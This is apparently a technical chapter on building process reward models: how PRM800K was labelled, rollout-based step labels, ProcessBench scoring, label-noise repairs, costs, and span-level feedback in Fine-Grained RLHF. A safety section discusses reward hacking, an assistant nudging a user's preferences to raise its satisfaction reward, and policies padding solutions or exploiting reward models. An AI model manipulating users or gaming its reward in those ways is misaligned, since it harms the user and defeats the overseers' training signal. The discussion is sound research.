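Labelers saw the correct final answer but no reference solution, since one might have biased them towards a single method. They gave each step one of three labels. A neutral step is correct, reasonable in context and easy to check. A positive step meets the same conditions and also makes progress. Every other step is negative, including a true statement that the labeler can't readily verify. In one record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 20! and 200,000. The model restates the task in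 its first line and proposes factoring both numbers in its second, and the labeler marked both lines neutral. The third line gives 200,000 as $2^9 \cdot 5^4$, which is 320,000, so it is negative. The lines after it have no labels.

In the first phase, the model generated several candidates for each step, the labeler rated them all, and the solution continued from a positive one picked at random. If every candidate was negative, the labeler could write a replacement. This was slow because many candidates repeated each other, labelers spent a lot of time on long and uninteresting solutions, and some solutions got stuck in strings of neutral steps. OpenAI dropped the design after about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final dataset.

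In the second phase, the model wrote complete solutions in advance and labelers stopped at the first negative step. OpenAI ran this phase in ten rounds and retrained its process reward model between them. In each round, the current reward model scored many solutions per problem, and labelers received those with high scores but wrong final answers. The reward model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these "convincing wrong answers", so a label there should improve it more than a label on an obvious mistake.

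Before joining the second phase, each labeler had to label 30 screening questions and agree with the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time. OpenAI also mixed 10 to 20 control problems into each round and removed labelers whose work had gotten worse. The unfiltered dataset holds 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. About 800,000 labels remain after excluding the control problems and the steps that labelers could not complete, covering 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

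The larger number overstates how many separate judgments people made. If a solution has seven good steps and a bad eighth, one search for a mistake yields eight labels. The selection also skews the data toward wrong solutions. Only 13.2% of second-phase solutions end in a correct answer, compared with 85.1% in the first phase. Even so, 74.1% of the labelled steps in the second phase are correct, because most wrong solutions start with correct steps.

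### Comparing the reward models

Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models with best-of-N selection. The generator writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model picks one, and a program checks the answer. On 500 held-out MATH problems with N = 1,860, the process reward model's choice was right 78.2% of the time. This model beat the outcome reward model at every N, and its lead grew as N increased. The outcome reward model was only slightly better than a majority vote.

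The ranking held on recent school and competition exams, with 100 solutions per question:

| Exam | Questions | Process reward model | Outcome reward model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

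The lead is three or four questions on the AMC competition papers, which are closest to the training problems. The outcome reward model did worse than a majority vote on the three AP exams.

These results don't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The outcome model's training set had 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, didn't overlap with PRM800K, and was about ten times as large. Training the outcome model on PRM800K would have been unfair too, since nearly all of those solutions are wrong. The outcome labels also came from checking final answers, so some solutions with faulty reasoning counted as correct.

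OpenAI therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the annotators and labelled solutions for training small reward models. The small models' base model was pretrained with about 200 times less compute. Each small model was trained on the same solutions with one of three kinds of label: the large model's step labels up to the first error, the large model's judgement of the whole solution, or a check of the final answer. Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The large model's judgement of the whole solution came second.

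This fixes the mismatch in training data and shows that false positives from the answer check explain only part of the gap. It doesn't show what effect human labels would have, because the large model applies one standard consistently and its step labels may be unusually easy for a smaller model of the same kind to learn. The experiment also compares equal numbers of solutions, not equal budgets. Still, it offers a plausible reason why Uesato and colleagues saw so little difference. On OpenAI's curves, a small amount of process supervision does about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision.

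OpenAI used the same set-up to estimate how much active selection improves data efficiency. A small reward model scored 1,000 solutions per problem, and the team built training sets from the ones it rated highly, with 80% of each set drawn from solutions with wrong answers. Lightman and colleagues compared the slopes of the fitted lines and estimated that this method was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as random selection. The result for the largest set fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because the set used a fifth of all the candidates and was therefore less varied. Retraining the selector between rounds, as OpenAI did while collecting PRM800K, was unstable in these tests and brought no improvement. The 2.6 estimate is therefore for a simplified procedure that used machine labels and did not retrain the selector.

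### What stopping at the first error costs

Lightman and colleagues defend stopping at the first error partly because it limits the labeller's work. To judge whether a solution is correct, a person has to read until they find a mistake or reach the end, and finding the first mistake takes the same reading. Labelling steps up to the first error should therefore take about as much work as judging the whole solution, and for a wrong solution it also records where the mistake is.

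But that assumes a person would otherwise have to give the verdict. On MATH, a program can compare the final answer with the reference at almost no cost, so all the time people spend labeling steps is extra. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test set for process reward models in logic and science, reports paying annotators 2 dollars for an item that took about ten minutes. At that rate, a single pass over PRM800K's 75,000 solutions would take 12,500 hours and cost 150,000 dollars. The real figure could easily be half or double that. The labeler on the 20! problem needed a little over four and a half minutes, including the time to rate four alternatives to the faulty line.

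When a program can check the final answer, human step labels add two kinds of information. They locate the mistake in solutions the program has marked wrong, and they catch errors in solutions it has marked right. The second kind becomes more valuable as problems get harder. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts examine solutions with correct final answers from a range of open models. They found errors in 3.5% of those solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems. The rates will differ for newer models, but a check on the final answer will miss such errors whichever model it grades. PRM800K contains relatively little of this second kind of information, since about 86% of its solutions end in a wrong answer. A team that already trains on verifiable rewards may do better to have its annotators label solutions that reach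 the right answer on hard problems.

A proof has no final answer to compare, so unless it is written in a formal language that a computer can check, a person or a model has to read it. The cost argument does hold for proofs that have to be read, but OpenAI's form of active selection is impossible for them because it relies on a program to identify which convincing solutions are wrong.

### What counts as a step

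Line breaks are a convenient way to divide a solution into steps, but models use them inconsistently. Zheng and colleagues found that some solutions consisted of many incomplete fragments, while others packed several inferences into one paragraph. They had a language model divide every solution again before the experts saw it. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a test set of competition proofs, excludes solutions made up of a few long, dense steps.

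Step length also affects the score. Suppose a process reward model gives every step a 0.98 chance of being correct, and the solution's score is the product of these probabilities. A ten-step solution then scores 0.82, and splitting each step in two would lower its score to 0.67. Lightman and colleagues acknowledge this bias against solutions with more steps. Using the minimum step score instead of the product avoids most of the bias, and in their test it lowered accuracy only from 78.2% to 77.6%.

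Step boundaries are harder to draw for agents, because one turn can include reasoning, a tool call and a task handed to another agent. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) note in *Annotrace* that ordinary text-annotation tools don't represent steps or tool calls, so annotators are unsure what the smallest unit should be.

Builders also need a rule for steps after the first error. In the problem of Mia's change, step 3 subtracts correctly from the wrong total of 18. Suppose the model then adds a fourth step: "Wait, 12 + 5 is 17, so the change is 3 dollars." Different projects would treat these steps differently:

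| Rule | Step 3, correct subtraction from a wrong total | Step 4, the correction |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K, second phase | No label | No label |
| Uesato and colleagues | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| *Beyond the First Error* | Incorrect | Correct |

*Beyond the First Error* (2025) proposed a labelling rule for reasoning models, which often go back and correct themselves. A step after an error counts as incorrect if it builds on the error, and as correct if it repairs the error or starts a sound new approach. Labels that stop at the first error can't teach a reward model that a recovery is good, and Uesato and colleagues' rule penalises recoveries. Stopping at the first error is still common, and it is the default in the annotation tool Potato. According to the tool's *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, the annotator clicks the first incorrect step and the software fills in the labels before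 it.

Correct but useless steps cause a different problem. PRM800K's instructions give the example of finding the last digit of $2^{10000}$. Working out the first few powers of 2 is good progress, but at some point the pattern should be clear, and further powers deserve only a neutral label. The instructions let the labeler place that point anywhere between $2^6$ and $2^{10}$. Counting neutral steps as negative instead of positive changed OpenAI's accuracy in choosing among finished solutions by less than one point. The distinction could matter more in reinforcement learning, where some policies have learned to pad their solutions with correct but needless steps.

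Usefulness is also hard to judge consistently. *PRO-Step* (2026) used one language model to label the steps of a system that searches for documents before answering, and a stronger model to audit the labels. Agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.82 for answer steps and 0.52 for search steps, but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added useful new information.

### How often people agree on steps

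Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first "major mistake", meaning a step that contains false information or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Of 91 candidates, 21 passed the entry test. The team later removed four of them for disagreeing too often with the others, along with about a fifth of the data.

Zheng and colleagues recruited people with doctoral-level mathematics. Even they hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem, so the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts judged each solution, and the team added up to two more until three agreed. It discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts agreed.

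More recent projects have asked people to label agents' steps. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) covers agents that use tools, and *When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) covers agents that operate a computer. In the second, an experienced annotator first removed uninformative actions, such as waiting or clicking on an empty area.

| Material | Judgment | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, difficult problems | First wrong step | 92%; kappa 0.915 |
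| GSM8K, right answers only | Whether all steps are sound | 87%; kappa 0.34 |
| GSM8K in *ProcessBench*, flawed solutions | First three experts pick the same step | 66.7% |
| Omni-MATH in *ProcessBench*, flawed solutions | First three experts pick the same step | 47.8% |
| Tool-using agents | Label for each step | 89.1%; kappa 0.767 |
| Computer-use agents | Label for each action | Fleiss' kappa 0.84 |

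The ProcessBench figures cover only the solutions kept after filtering, so agreement across all solutions was lower. The kappa of 0.915 is also slightly inflated, because the team measured agreement on the same problems they had used to remove annotators.

The second row matters most for catching bad reasoning behind right answers. Most right-answer solutions to grade-school problems are sound, so annotators would agree about 80% of the time by chance. Wrong-answer solutions usually contain a clear slip, but with right-answer solutions annotators often have to decide whether a loosely worded step is really an error. One annotator marked a solution as faulty because it had a blank line before the answer.

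In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), automatic graders also matched human labels less well on an agent's process than on its outcome. This held in all three settings tested and through successive redesigns of the graders.

### The safety argument for process labels

Lightman and colleagues argue that process supervision is safer than outcome supervision as well as more effective. It rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, so the model's reasoning should stay understandable. Outcome supervision rewards whatever produces a good result, which in the worst case includes exploiting the reward.

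Uesato and colleagues argue more specifically that process feedback removes one incentive for tampering, such as manipulating a user's preferences, though it doesn't rule tampering out. An assistant that helps the same user every day and is rewarded for the user's overall satisfaction could raise its reward by nudging the user towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If a person instead rates each action on its merits, the nudge may still change what the user wants later, but that change can't raise the reward for the nudge itself, so training doesn't reinforce the nudge for that effect.

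The argument depends on raters judging the step itself, not its expected results. Uesato and colleagues point out that raters may defer to a step's outcome instead, which brings the incentive back. Rollout labels have this weakness by design because they score a step by how often its completions reach the right answer. Raters must also understand the step. A program can measure a chip layout's power use, but judging each placement decision takes an expert. Finally, a model's written steps may not reflect the computation that produced its answer, so approving the text doesn't guarantee that the underlying reasoning was sound.

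Neither study tested the tampering argument. OpenAI used its reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train a policy. Its claim that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performs better, rests on those selection results. Uesato and colleagues did train policies, but trace error was 3.8% with the process reward model and 3.4% with the outcome reward model, too close to separate. They expect the difference to be larger outside mathematics, because bad reasoning rarely helps in mathematics, while manipulating a user can raise reported satisfaction. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* also says it is unknown how far the results extend beyond mathematics. The safety case is a reasonable argument about incentives, but it has not been tested directly, and policies can learn to exploit a process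 reward model too.

### Human step labels in 2025 and 2026

Human step labels were the main source of training data in early work on process reward models, and for a time they were clearly the best. In late 2024, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on PRM800K and tested how well it located the first error. It averaged 56.5 on a scale that combines accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on correct ones. The best existing open process reward model, of the same size and model family, scored 42.1, and Math-Shepherd, trained on rollout labels, scored 31.5. But o1-mini, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 87.9 when given only a prompt.

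Machine labels have improved since then, although *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that labels from rollouts can still be worse than human ones. People now seem to do most of their step labelling for test sets and audits. The test sets now take a lot of expert time. Pandit and colleagues needed more than 500 hours of expert work for 1,860 steps across 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours per solution. Their annotators labelled every step, marking it incorrect if it relied on an earlier mistake or cited a theorem without adequate justification.

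The expensive human labeling produced a much harder test than ProcessBench. A leading process reward model scored 78.3 at finding the first error in ProcessBench but 37.3 on this test. GPT-5 scored 69.7 on this test, and 75.7 when it labeled every step and the researchers used those labels to locate the first error. Weaker models accepted nearly every step as correct. These scores date from 2025, and stronger models have come out since, but the human labels remain useful for testing new models.

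Audits are far cheaper, because people check only a sample of the machine's labels:

- In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), reviewers corrected 46 of 450 labels, or about 10%.
- In *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), the labels for data-analysis agents were 86% accurate in 100 spot checks.
- In *PRO-Step*, the researchers agreed with 84% of the step labels in 50 runs.

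An observed rate of 86% from 100 checks is compatible with a true rate of about 78% to 91%. Reviewers who can see the machine's label may also accept it too readily, so a team should have some of the sample labelled blind.

Agreement between models can't replace these checks. In *Annotrace*, two models labelling the same agent runs agreed 91% of the time. But in *AgentProcessBench*, three reference models matched the final human labels on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps, while human experts agreed with each other on 89.1%.

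Human labellers are probably most needed outside mathematics. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes that labelling long reasoning costs more in law and medicine, so developers in those fields often use language models to label instead. When the researchers flipped some of PRM800K's labels, process reward models that output a score for each step performed much worse. Models that write a critique before judging held up better in mathematics, but lost that advantage when the researchers trained them across many fields.

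## Generating step labels by machine

Rollout labels use automatic checks of final answers to estimate how a person would judge each step. If a model can often reach the correct answer from a given step, that step is probably sound. The main alternative is to have a language model read the solution and judge each step directly.

### How a rollout label is made

Much later work follows the procedure that Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) set out in *Math-Shepherd*. It needs a problem with a known answer, a solution split into steps, and a completer, which is a language model that continues partial solutions. For each step $t$, the team does the following:

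1. Cut the solution off after step $t$.
2. Have the completer finish it $N$ times, sampling at random so that the attempts differ.
3. Compare each final answer $a_j$ with the known answer $a^*$.
4. Turn the number of matches into a label.

The soft label is the share of completions that reach the right answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one of them does, and 0 otherwise:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*] \qquad\qquad y_t^{\text{hard}} = \max_{j}\, \mathbf{1}[a_j = a^*]$$

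Take the problem of Mia's change again, where the right answer is 3 dollars and the model makes its mistake in step 2. Eight completions from each step might turn out like this:

| Solution cut after | Completions reaching 3 dollars | Soft label | Hard label | Careful annotator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1: 4 × 3 = 12 | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | 1 | Correct |
| Step 2: 12 + 5 = 18 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 1 | Incorrect |
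| Step 3: 20 − 18 = 2 | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 | Incorrect |

Two completions from step 2 corrected the sum 12 + 5 to 17 and reached the right answer. The hard label therefore marks the faulty step as correct and places the first error one step too late.

Wang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to complete the solution eight times from every step. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH without any human step labels. They then labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels made with a 70-billion-parameter model and four completions per step matched the hand labels on 86% of those steps.

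Given 256 solutions to each of 500 MATH problems, the resulting process reward model selected a correct one 44.5% of the time, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. As the reward in reinforcement learning, it raised another model's accuracy on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while an outcome reward model raised it to 31.3%. But it did slightly worse than a majority vote at selecting among the improved model's solutions. Wang and colleagues suspect that the reward model was too weak to supervise the improved model.

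### Sampling error with eight completions

Suppose each completion from a step succeeds independently with probability $p$. The soft label then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

which is 0.18 when $p = 0.5$ and $N = 8$. Halving it takes 32 completions. The two successes in eight after step 2 are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 3% to 65%.

Hard labels behave differently, because the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts:

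$$P(y_t^{\text{hard}} = 1) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

If completions from a wrong step still reach the right answer 5% of the time, the hard label marks that step correct with probability 19% at four completions, 34% at eight and 81% at 32. More completions therefore make soft labels more precise but hard labels more lenient. Wang and colleagues saw this in their hand-labelled sample, where hard labels became less accurate beyond four completions while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Hard labels can also reject correct steps on difficult problems. With eight completions, a correct step from which the completer succeeds 5% of the time gets a hard label of 0 about two times in three.

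The raw count is therefore worth storing, even for a team that trains on hard labels. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) uses the binomial model to show that positive labels are least reliable when they are based on few successes. A step with one success in eight gets the same hard label as a step with seven, but its label is much more likely to be wrong.

### Rescued steps and weak completers

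More completions reduce sampling error, but two systematic errors remain. A capable completer can recover from a wrong step, so the step is labeled correct, and a weak completer can fail after a correct step, so the step is labeled wrong.

Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, show how a process reward model trained on rollout labels learns to overrate incorrect steps and underrate correct ones. In one solution, the model gave 88.9 out of 100 to a step that treats 481 as prime, although 481 is 13 × 37. In another, it gave 40.3 to a step that correctly converts 212 in base 3 to 23.

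In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured how common such errors are by making rollout labels for 3,400 solutions whose first error human experts had already located. With eight completions per step, the labels differed from the experts' judgments about the first error in 51.8% of solutions when the completer was Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, and in 56.2% when it was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These figures aren't directly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 86%, which counts single steps. If each step label were right 86% of the time independently, all seven labels in a seven-step solution would be right only 35% of the time.

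Ding and colleagues also measured how often each completer solved each problem from scratch. Labels that put the error too early clustered on problems the completer rarely solved. For the stronger Qwen model, labels that put it too late clustered on problems it usually solved, where it could easily repair a mistake. With a better completer, fewer labels are too early but more may be too late, so a team should match the completer to the difficulty of the problems instead of using the strongest model available.

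Some completions also reach the right answer through bad reasoning. This is a serious problem on hard mathematics, since Zheng and colleagues examined right-answer solutions to Omni-MATH problems and found faulty steps in about half of them.

### Chance of success is different from correctness

These errors arise because a rollout label estimates a particular model's chance of reaching the right answer from a given point. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, compare this to a value model, which predicts future success, while a process reward model should judge whether the current step is correct. The rollout label for 12 + 5 = 18 depends on which model continues from it, even though the equation is always wrong.

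The distinction affects how a team should combine step scores. Multiplying the scores makes sense if each one is the probability that a single step is correct. But if each score is a forecast of the final result, multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. For example, suppose a correct solution to a hard problem has success rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 1 after its three steps. The product is 0.35, even though the last forecast, which is based on the whole solution, is 1. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for reward models trained on rollout labels, while the product or minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or a model judge.

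Another option is to label each step by how much the success rate changes. In the example of Mia's change, the rate falls from 0.875 to 0.25 at step 2, which identifies the step that the hard label missed. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes several methods that use this change as the label, and others that train one model to predict correctness and future success separately. A change is noisier than a single rate because it combines two estimates. With eight completions at each point, the drop of 0.625 is about three standard errors, but a drop of 0.2 could easily be chance.

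### How ProcessBench scores a located error

In ProcessBench, the expert-labelled test set that Ding and colleagues used, the model under test must return the number of the first faulty step, counting from 0, or −1 if every step is correct. The problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

In one case, the problem is to find a whole number $n$ between 0 and 180 for which $\cos n^\circ = \cos 568^\circ$. Step 0 recalls that cosine repeats every 360 degrees, and step 1 reduces 568 to 208. Step 2 then claims that $\cos\theta = \cos(180^\circ - \theta)$, which has the wrong sign, so the first incorrect step is step 2. A model that returns 3 gets no credit, even though step 3 builds on the mistake. A process reward model's prediction is the first step it classifies as incorrect, which for some models is the first step that scores below a threshold.

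Zheng and colleagues calculate accuracy separately on flawed solutions ($A_e$) and correct ones ($A_c$), then take the harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 A_e A_c}{A_e + A_c}$$

F1 here is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on flawed ones, whereas F1 usually combines precision and recall. This prevents a model from scoring well by accepting every solution. For example, a reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels accepted 96.6% of correct MATH solutions but located the error in only 18.9% of flawed ones. The ordinary average of the two accuracies is 57.8, but the F1 is 31.6.

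### Rollouts, model judges and people compared

Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on step labels from different sources. One source was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general language model that acted as a judge, reading each solution and checking every step. They tested the resulting reward models on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight solutions, averaged over seven sets of problems.

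| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answers, best of eight | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Rollouts, Qwen team's data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Model judge, same data | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The second and third rows give the cleanest comparison because only the labels differ. The human labels are for different solutions to different problems, so their lead may not be due to the labels alone. Still, the reward model trained on PRM800K was the best at finding errors on both Olympiad-level collections, even though PRM800K is the smallest set in the table and covers only MATH problems.

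On GSM8K, the reward model trained on the team's own rollout labels had the best F1, at 74.0. It did poorly on harder problems, as would be expected from Ding and colleagues' analysis. On OlympiadBench, it accepted only 41.3% of correct solutions, compared with 97.1% for the model trained on the judge's labels and 87.3% for the one trained on PRM800K. It located the error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions, compared with 24.7% for the judge's labels and 35.7% for PRM800K.

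Best-of-eight selection reverses the order of the last three rows, though the differences are small and a majority vote scored higher than all of them, at 66.2%. Selection is scored only on whether the final answer is right, which is also what rollout labels predict. On Omni-MATH solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning, the reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 1.2% of cases and the one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%. A team that tests its reward models only by selection could therefore choose the labels that train the worst model for finding faulty steps.

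Model judges vary widely too. When prompted to find the first error in ProcessBench solutions, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 61.2 and the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview 71.5, while the small Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 5.1. On OlympiadBench, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct accepted 92.6% of correct solutions but located only 38.7% of the errors, while QwQ-32B-Preview located 61.4% of the errors but rejected nearly half of the correct solutions. These models date from 2024 and current ones are much stronger, but a team should still measure both rates on a human-labelled sample before trusting a judge.

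### Keeping the labels on which two methods agree

Rollouts and judges tend to fail in different ways, so Zhang and colleagues combined them. Their consensus filter keeps a solution only if both methods put the first error at the same step. It kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A reward model trained on the filtered set was much better at locating errors than one trained on all the rollout labels, and about as good as one trained on all the judge's labels.

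They then filtered 3 million solutions down to 1.5 million. The final 7-billion-parameter reward model averaged 73.5 on ProcessBench, and a 72-billion-parameter version averaged 78.3. The judge that helped filter the data scored only 61.2, so the smaller model did more than imitate it. The improvement over the earlier experiments came from the larger dataset as well as the filter. The 7-billion-parameter model also chose answers better than a majority vote did, and 67.6% of its choices were right.

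The larger dataset helped settle how to use the counts. Soft and hard labels performed about equally well before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring more than one, two or up to seven successes in eight before calling a step correct, and results got worse as the threshold rose. A stricter threshold rejects more rescued steps, but it also rejects more sound steps on hard problems, which probably did more harm.

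The filter can't remove an error that both methods make, and it probably discards many of the hardest solutions, because the methods are most likely to disagree on those. Even so, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found that the 2025 consensus-filtered model had the best overall ProcessBench score in its comparison, although a newer method was better on the MATH problems. A reward model trained on pseudo-labels did very badly.

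### Repairing noisy rollout labels

Ding and colleagues tried to correct rollout labels without a stronger judge. They kept only problems that the completer solved reasonably often and divided each soft label by the completer's success rate on the whole problem, capping the result at 1. If the completer solves a problem half the time and succeeds in three of eight attempts from a given step, the label rises from 0.375 to 0.75. They applied these soft labels only near the apparent error, where hard labels are most often wrong. In their test, the share of noisy labels fell from 51.8% to 29.4% for the Qwen completer and from 56.2% to 19.1% for the Llama completer. Some of that reduction comes from leaving out hard problems, which doesn't help a team that needs labels for them.

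Xie and colleagues dealt with rescued steps directly. They generated 128,000 solutions, with about a million steps in total, and completed the solution eight times from each step. A 7-billion-parameter judge then checked the successful completions for any that explicitly corrected the step, and those no longer counted as successes for it. In the example of Mia's change, neither success after step 2 would count, so the step's hard label would change from 1 to 0.

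Next, they trained a process reward model and used its own scores to revise the labels. Let $\tilde{y}_t$ be the current label of step $t$ and $r_t$ the reward model's score. The new label is

$$\tilde{y}_t^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } |r_t - \tilde{y}_t| > \delta \\ \tilde{y}_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

They revised the labels and retrained the model on them three times, lowering $\delta$ from 0.3 to 0.2 and then 0.1. If the model scores a step labeled 1 at 0.35, the first round changes the label to 0.35. If the score is 0.85, the label stays at 1 until the last round.

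| Training labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | Right answers, best of eight |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After removing self-corrected completions | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After three rounds of relabelling | 57.4 | 75.9% |

Error finding improved greatly, and the final score is close to the 56.5 of the model trained on PRM800K. In selection, the final model only caught up with a majority vote, which got 75.8%.

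The relabelling could replace good labels with the reward model's own mistakes. Xie and colleagues justify it by saying that little noise remains once the judge has removed self-corrected completions, so when the reward model strongly disagrees with a label, the label is probably wrong. But when they checked this kind of label against human labels from PRM800K, the filtering had raised accuracy only from 66.5% to 69.3% for the completer they used in training, which leaves a lot of noise.

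Relabelling was also meant to correct the labels of sound steps that looked wrong because of weak completions, but on hard problems it mostly failed to. On OlympiadBench, the share of flawed solutions in which the reward model located the error rose from 12.6% to 35.8% over the whole process, but the share of correct solutions it accepted stayed at about 60%. Ding and colleagues' best model accepted only 47.8% of correct solutions, and both repairs work much better against undetected errors than against false alarms.

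### What machine labels cost

Sampling eight completions per step takes 80 completions for a ten-step solution, and Xie and colleagues needed about 8 million for their million steps. Small models make this affordable. Ding and colleagues produced 197,000 training examples in 374.5 GPU hours, about two days on a machine with eight GPUs. At 2 dollars per GPU hour, that is about 750 dollars, or 0.4 cents per example. They saved a lot by not labelling the steps of solutions with correct answers, and reported that their cheapest set-up cost 6% as much as the ordinary procedure. Ordinary rollout labels might then cost around 6 cents per solution. *LSR-Ben* paid its annotators 2 dollars per item, about 30 times as much.

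A judge doesn't necessarily need less computing than rollouts. Ding and colleagues timed a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that checked one solution every two seconds on four GPUs. At that speed, 197,000 solutions would take about 440 GPU hours, slightly more than their rollouts took. With either method, a team that keeps only 40% of its solutions after filtering uses two and a half times as much computing for each one it keeps. Even then, computing costs far less than human labour for problems with known answers. A judge can also label work with no answer to check, such as a proof, which rollouts can't label.

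## Marking sentences and spans

Most questions people ask a language model have no final answer that a program can check, and the replies don't divide into steps. But errors such as a wrong date or a digression in the middle of a good paragraph still have a location. Fine-Grained RLHF, introduced by Wu and colleagues in 2023, has people mark these places and trains the policy on the marks. Its models are tiny by current standards, but it is still useful to study in full because the team documented the labelling closely and had the same workers compare whole answers to the same questions.

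### How workers labelled QA-Feedback

QA-Feedback takes its questions from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. One is who was prime minister of Canada in 1920, which is ambiguous because Arthur Meighen succeeded Robert Borden that year. Each question comes with relevant Wikipedia passages and a human-written reference answer. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, T5-large, on 1,000 of the reference answers. The model then answered the other 2,853 training questions and 500 development questions, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk marked the errors in one answer to each question.

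Workers were instructed to keep each span as short as possible and to limit it to one piece of information. They chose among five labels: irrelevant, repetitive, incoherent, inconsistent with the passages, and unverifiable from the passages. The researchers later merged these into two error types, depending on whether a worker needs the passages to spot the error. For incompleteness, the third type, workers classified each missing passage sentence as an answer to the question, major background, or minor background. Finally, they corrected the answer with as few changes as possible.

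Each span could have only one label, and irrelevance took priority. Once a worker had marked a phrase as irrelevant, nobody checked whether it was true. This saved time but left some factual errors unlabeled, so the data understate how often the model got its facts wrong. Relevance-type errors made up 76% of the marked spans and factual errors 24%.

About 70 people took a five-question entry test, and the team hired 15 of them.

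### From spans to fixed segments

Two workers independently marked 300 of the answers, and their spans rarely had the same boundaries. Such differences can greatly lower measured agreement. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compares spans by the share of each span's characters that the other annotator also marked, and takes the harmonic mean of the two shares. Suppose one worker highlights "1896" in the canal answer and another highlights all of "It opened to shipping in 1896." The second span covers all four characters of the first, but the first covers only 4 of the second's 30. The harmonic mean of 1 and 4/30 is 0.24, a low score even though both workers noticed the same mistake.

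Wu and colleagues therefore trained on fixed segments. They used a program to split each answer into sentences, then split the sentences at commas and semicolons into sub-sentences. A segment counts as faulty if any span of the relevant type overlaps it. On these segments the workers agreed well:

| Error type | Training unit | Raw agreement | Units with the error | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
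| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent | Sub-sentence | 83% | 48% | 0.66 |
| False or unverifiable | Sentence | 92% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Incomplete | Whole answer | 85% | 75% | 0.60 |

The kappas are estimates from the published class counts, not figures that Wu and colleagues report. They assume that both workers found errors at the rate in those counts. For relevance, the training data hold 7,379 faulty sub-sentences and 8,059 clean ones, which gives

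$$p_e = 0.478^2 + 0.522^2 = 0.501 \qquad\qquad \kappa = \frac{0.83 - 0.501}{1 - 0.501} \approx 0.66$$

The factual estimate is the least certain, because its counts (1,600 faulty sentences and 3,411 clean ones) leave out sentences whose only error was irrelevance. If 20% of all sentences contained a factual error, kappa would be 0.75. Completeness has the second-highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa. Three-quarters of the answers were incomplete, so two workers labelling at random at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time.

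Fixed segments make the labels more consistent by discarding detail. The reward model learns that sentence 3 contains a factual error, but not that the error is "1896".

### From labels to a reward

Wu and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each error type. The relevance and factuality models label every segment +1 for "no error" or −1 for "error". Both take the question and answer as input, and the factuality model also takes the passages.

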